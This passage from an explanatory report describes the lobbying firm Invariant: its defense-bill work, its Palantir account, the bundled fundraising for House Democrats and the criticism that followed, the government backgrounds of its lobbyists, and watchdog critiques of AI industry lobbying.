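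Section 1061 of the act also includes provisions on autonomous weapons policy, according to Legis1. These provisions matter to Anduril, but there is no evidence that Invariant lobbied on the section for Anduril or anyone else.

Most of the firm's known work on the act was about what the Pentagon buys. In its December 2025 *Lobbying Report* for Palantir, Invariant said it advocated for information technology funding but again only monitored AI issues. Congress.wiki's *Appen AI Inc* links Appen to AI translation provisions in H.R. 3838, the House version. Mach Industries sought support for its kind of weapons in both the authorization act and the defense appropriations bill (U.S. Senate, 2026).

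In the Mach report, Invariant cited the authorization act by its public law number, 119-60, because it had become law by then. The citation doesn't show that Mach got what it wanted. It is also unclear whether the translation provisions survived into the final text. Even if they did, Lilt, other translation companies and the Pentagon may have asked for similar wording. There is no public evidence that would justify crediting Invariant, such as a draft from its lobbyists that matches the law or a congressional aide's account of where a provision came from.

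The requests for fiscal year 2027 were just as specific. Merlin Labs lobbied on autonomous aircraft and Valthos on detecting biological threats. Whether either company succeeded is unconfirmed. Legis1 reported that Valthos ended its contract with Invariant while Congress was still working on the bill.

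## Criticism over Palantir, party fundraising and lobbyists from government

The most pointed public criticism of Invariant concerns its work for Palantir, which sells data analysis and AI software to businesses, the military and immigration agencies. Invariant's lobbyists have also raised millions of dollars for the Democratic Congressional Campaign Committee (DCCC), which works to elect Democrats to the House. Critics see a conflict between this fundraising and the work for Palantir because of Palantir's part in the Trump administration's deportations. A broader complaint, about the whole AI industry, is that government staff go on to lobby their former colleagues.

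### What Palantir paid for

Palantir paid Invariant $560,000 in 2025 and was its third-largest client, Shaw reported in *DCCC Rakes in Millions From Palantir Lobbyists* (2026). That is $140,000 a quarter, about twice the firm's average, but only 1.2% of the firm's lobbying income for the year. According to Shaw, Invariant lobbied for Palantir on technology procurement at the Defense Department, AI policy and border surveillance technology.

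Invariant's *Lobbying Report* of December 18, 2025 covers a wider range of work. Besides Pentagon software and the monitoring of AI issues, it has a long section on health. Invariant sought funding for three federal data programs, made recommendations on a pandemic preparedness law, discussed the software behind the organ transplant network, and told lawmakers how hospitals use Palantir's products. A section on tax concerns how the Internal Revenue Service could use commercial technology to fight fraud. The report does not mention immigration or the border, so the border work that Shaw described presumably appears in a different report.

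Palantir's own lobbyists concentrated on defense. Palantir (2025) reported spending $1.23 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2025 and listed Army intelligence, battlefield awareness, space command and Air Force data analytics as its subjects. Invariant therefore seems to have covered health and tax work that Palantir's staff did not, at least in that quarter.

The fee was a small part of Palantir's lobbying budget. In 2025, Palantir spent more than $3.3 million on outside firms and another $6 million in-house, according to *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) by the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group that tracks corporate influence on the executive branch. Palantir reported $2.08 million for the second quarter of 2026 alone, according to Legis1, nearly four times what it paid Invariant in all of 2025.

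Those two sums probably overlap, because a company with its own lobbyists must include payments to outside firms in the total it reports. NOTUS, a Washington news site, puts all of Palantir's federal lobbying that year at "more than $6 million", which is consistent with an overlap. If they do overlap, Invariant received about 17% of the outside fees and 9% of Palantir's total federal lobbying spending.

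Palantir has since hired widely in both parties. In the first half of 2026 it used thirteen outside firms. Two with close ties to Trump, Miller Strategies and Ballard Partners, earned $390,000 and $300,000. Palantir also hired a former Democratic senator and the former chief of staff to Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, according to *Palantir Goes on a Democratic Lobbyist Hiring Spree* (Shaw, 2026). Invariant was one of several ways for the company to reach Democrats.

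### How bundling works

A lobbyist bundles contributions by collecting them from clients, colleagues and other contacts and delivering them together. Each donor has to stay within the legal limits, but the lobbyist gets credit for far more than one person may give. Shaw writes that this often helps lobbyists gain access to party leaders and senior staff.

According to the Federal Election Commission's (FEC) *Lobbyist bundling disclosure*, campaign committees must disclose bundled contributions on Form 3L when a lobbyist forwards, or gets credit for, two or more contributions that together exceed a threshold in one reporting period. The threshold for 2026 is $24,000. The FEC calculates it by multiplying the $15,000 in the statute by 1.59695 to account for inflation since 2006, then rounding to the nearest $100 (Stoetzer, 2026, *Lobbyist bundling disclosure threshold increases (2026)*).

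The form gives each lobbyist's name, address, employer and total. It doesn't connect the money to any of the lobbyist's clients.

The totals can also exceed the money raised. In one of the FEC's examples, two lobbyists and three other people host an event that brings in $25,000, and the committee credits every host with the full amount. It must then report $25,000 for each lobbyist, or $50,000 in all. Committees also report the same bundles twice, once for the month or quarter and again for the half-year, so adding up all the forms would double-count them.

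### Invariant's share of the House Democrats' money

Shaw found in the DCCC's FEC filing that lobbyists at firms representing Palantir bundled $2.9 million for the committee in January 2026. Invariant's lobbyists bundled more than $1.8 million of that. The other $1.1 million came through Brownstein Hyatt Farber Schreck's leaders, lobbyists and political action committee.

Shaw calculated that the $2.9 million was 38% of the committee's contributions for the month, which implies a total of about $7.6 million. But the DCCC announced raising more than $10 million in January, a figure that presumably includes other kinds of receipts. Invariant's share was therefore about 24% of the contributions, or at most 18% of everything the committee raised.

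Lobbyists bundled a total of $3.6 million for the DCCC that month, according to *DCCC Sets Lobbyist Cash Record as Dems Campaign on Affordability* (Shaw, 2026), so about half came through Invariant. The record rose to $4.1 million in February.

Invariant had raised even more a year earlier. Its lobbyists bundled $2.5 million in January 2025, and the next monthly filing added $1.3 million, Shaw reported. Shaw later gave the sum of the two, $3.8 million, as the firm's minimum for all of 2025, so the true total may be higher. The committee raised $10.8 million from lobbyists in the first half of that year, a record for any six months, according to Shaw (2025) in *While They're Losing the Public, Democrats Are Winning on K Street*. Invariant's minimum for the year equals about a third of that amount.

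The DCCC would still have managed without Invariant, whose known fundraising total from January 2025 through January 2026 is about $5.6 million, or 4.5% of the $125.4 million the committee had raised for the election by then.

Invariant also hosted a fundraiser for Senate Democratic leaders in February 2025, where Heather Podesta posed for a photograph with Chuck Schumer, the party's Senate leader. Shaw thought the firm's lobbyists had probably bundled large sums there too, but gave no amount.

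Headlines about "Palantir lobbyists" are accurate but can mislead. Invariant has many other clients, and the figures don't show how much of the bundled money came from Palantir, its employees or people who care about its business. Some of the lobbyists who raised the money may never have worked on the Palantir account. It is safer to say that people at a firm Palantir employs raised the money than to say that Palantir raised it.

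### The argument over deportations

Palantir is one of the biggest contractors for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that carries out deportations. ICE awarded it contracts worth $435 million between 2011 and June 2026, according to *Palantir Technologies Inc*, a profile by the American Friends Service Committee, a Quaker organization that campaigns against the company's immigration work. The profile cites an ICE official who said Palantir's technology had raised the agency's success rate in locating people from around 27% to just under 80%. One recent $30 million contract is for ImmigrationOS, an AI system that helps ICE track and deport immigrants.

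Critics argue that House Democrats can't credibly oppose this work while relying on Palantir's lobbyists for money. Shaw (2025), in *DCCC Scores Massive Palantir and SpaceX Lobbyist Cash Haul*, wrote that elected Democrats had failed to mount a strong opposition to Trump partly because they had "financially tied their political futures" to companies that benefit from his administration. Activists have applied the same reasoning to individual politicians. In February 2026 an immigrant rights group planned a rally at Representative Josh Gottheimer's office to press him to give away donations from Palantir, according to Janoski (2026), in *Immigrant rights group targets N.J. Democrats over campaign cash from Palantir*.

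The evidence shows that Invariant's lobbyists were well placed to get a hearing from Democratic leaders, but not that the money changed what those leaders did. In early 2025, while the committee was taking in Invariant's bundled contributions, Jeffries and Schumer introduced a bill to restrict the access of Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency to Treasury payment systems, even though Musk's SpaceX was also an Invariant client. House Democrats were also in the minority and had no power to award or cancel ICE contracts.

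Few of the people involved have answered the criticism. Invariant has made no known public reply. Representative Suzan DelBene, who chairs the DCCC, did not respond when Shaw asked her to comment for his article on the committee's record lobbyist fundraising. Palantir did not immediately respond to NOTUS.

The fullest defense came from Cristina Antelo, a Democrat who runs Ferox Strategies, another of Palantir's lobbying firms. She told NOTUS that the account of Palantir circulating in Washington was inaccurate and that people had read only "half story" versions. She said her firm wanted to inform the members of Congress who oversee the company's work. Invariant describes some of its work in much the same way.

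### The five lobbyists on the Cognition account

Invariant, like most of its competitors, depends on the revolving door, the movement of people between government and lobbying jobs. All five lobbyists on its registration for Cognition had worked in Congress, and three had also worked for federal agencies.

| Lobbyist | Last government post listed | Year left | Latest end of a one-year waiting period |
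|---|---|---|---|
| Sean Sweeney | Deputy director of legislative affairs, CHIPS Program Office, Commerce Department | 2025 | October 2026 |
| Theodore Tanzer | Senior counsel, House Energy and Commerce Committee | 2024 | End of 2025 |
| Joel Richard | Senior counsel to Representative Ted Deutch | 2021 | End of 2022 |
| Dena Baron Smith | Subcommittee staff director, House Appropriations Committee | 2021 | End of 2022 |
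| Jack Schuler | Budget director, House Armed Services Committee | 2019 | End of 2020 |

The team also had contacts in both parties. Sweeney had worked for Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat. Tanzer had been a fellow in the office of John Thune, who became the Republican majority leader in 2025.

Federal law (18 U.S.C. § 207) makes some former officials wait before they lobby their old colleagues. The rules depend on the post and usually on the salary. A House aide who earned at least 75% of a member's pay must wait one year before lobbying his or her former office or committee. For a Senate aide at that level, the one-year ban covers the entire Senate. Senior executive branch officials must wait a year before lobbying their former department. Former senators and cabinet secretaries must wait two years.

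A separate, permanent ban covers specific matters, such as one company's grant or contract, that an executive branch official worked on personally and substantially.

Nothing suggests that any of the five broke these rules. Richard, Baron Smith and Schuler had left government years before Cognition hired Invariant. Sweeney and Tanzer had left more recently, but the registration gives only years and no salaries, so it isn't clear whether a waiting period applied to either of them. Even if one did, Tanzer could have lobbied House members outside his old committee, and Sweeney's time at Commerce would not have stopped him from lobbying Congress.

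Until 2024, Jessica Powell, another Invariant lobbyist, was deputy chief of staff to Representative Steve Womack, a member of the House Appropriations Committee. Invariant (2025) listed her as a lobbyist for Air Space Intelligence in the first quarter of 2025, on funding in that year's defense bills. The waiting period for a member's aide covers only that member's office, so Powell could lobby the rest of the committee right away.

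Baron Smith's career shows what clients get from a lobbyist's government experience. She spent 22 years on the staff of the House Appropriations Committee, which decides how much agencies can spend. In early 2025 she lobbied for goTenna, a communications company that paid $80,000 for the quarter. Invariant (2025) listed one of her tasks as "Educate and support funding" for the company's kind of technology in the homeland security appropriations bill. She had been out of government for more than three years and the lobbying was legal, but critics of the revolving door object mainly to legal work like this.

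Invariant continues to hire from government. Invariant (2026) listed Jim Durrett as a new lobbyist in its report for the second quarter of 2026 on its client Karpowership, which builds floating power plants. Durrett was deputy chief of staff in the vice president's office in 2025.

### The watchdogs' case against AI lobbying

Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, objects to the number of AI lobbyists and to who employs them. It counted 3,570 in 2025, which was 26% of all federal lobbyists and 168% more than in 2022. Sludge reported that 91 of the 100 organizations that hired the most AI lobbyists were companies or corporate trade groups. The US Chamber of Commerce had 91 lobbyists working on AI, and Microsoft had 63.

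Mike Tanglis, a co-author of the report, told Sludge that executives and their lobbyists were on course to decide how AI safety works and when companies must alert the authorities. He compared this to Wall Street's earlier insistence that outsiders couldn't understand finance and should let the industry regulate itself.

The 26% figure measures how many lobbyists reported working on AI, and some of them may have spent only a few hours on it. An Invariant lobbyist who monitors AI for one client counts as much as a specialist who works only on AI. The finding about employers supports Public Citizen's argument more strongly, because it shows that Congress hears about AI mostly from companies with money at stake.

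The Revolving Door Project's *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026) counted 98 senior officials who had gone to work in the AI industry by August 3. The group's newsletter nine days later, *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026), put the count above 100. OpenAI had hired 22 of them, Anthropic 14, Meta nine and Palantir three. The group argues that these hires bring companies inside knowledge that helps them win contracts and weaken regulation. It wants the next Democratic administration to keep these former officials out of senior jobs, especially in AI policy and procurement.

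The group concedes that Trump's cuts may have forced out some officials who had planned to stay, but says they could have found work outside AI and lobbying.

Both groups criticize the industry in general. Sludge's article on the Public Citizen report names Invariant only when citing Bloomberg on lobbying revenue. The Revolving Door Project's newsletter doesn't mention Invariant, and its examples are people who work directly for AI companies. Two of them, Morgan Dwyer and Benjamin Schwartz, went to OpenAI from the same CHIPS office where Sweeney worked. Unlike an AI company, a lobbying firm can use his experience for many clients at once.

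### Do lobbyists supply expertise?

Lobbyists usually answer such criticism by saying they provide knowledge that both sides lack. Bruce Mehlman told Bloomberg Government that he had spent his career "explaining Washington to Silicon Valley and Silicon Valley to Washington".

Invariant's lobbyists plausibly offer clients useful knowledge of how government works. Cognition was new to federal lobbying, and the people it hired had spent years writing budgets and advising committees. A young software company would struggle to learn on its own how a defense or spending bill moves through Congress.

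There is less evidence that Invariant's lobbyists bring lawmakers knowledge of AI. None of the five on the Cognition account listed a technical job, so much of what they tell Congress about the product probably comes from Cognition. Some lobbyists at other firms have worked on AI for longer. Tony Samp of DLA Piper was the founding director of the Senate AI Caucus, a group of senators interested in the subject. Others took up AI recently. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the tech lobbying group Chamber of Progress, told Bloomberg Government that if you had lobbied on technology, you had "probably rebranded yourself as an AI lobbyist".

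Invariant's reports also tend to pair education with a request. For Air Space Intelligence, its lobbyists aimed to "educate Members and advocate for funding." For Merlin Labs, Invariant reported educating members about American-made autonomous aircraft in connection with the 2027 defense authorization bill. Lawmakers deciding whether the Pentagon should buy such aircraft need to know what they can do, and the information may well have been accurate, but Merlin's lobbyists have little reason to mention a competitor's better aircraft or suggest that the Pentagon doesn't need any.

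Academics told the Associated Press that AI lobbyists have an edge over impartial policy groups because the lobbyists present their contacts with lawmakers as education, according to Sludge. Invariant doesn't have to publish its briefings, so outsiders can't check how balanced they are. Lawmakers can correct for any bias if they also hear from people with no financial stake.
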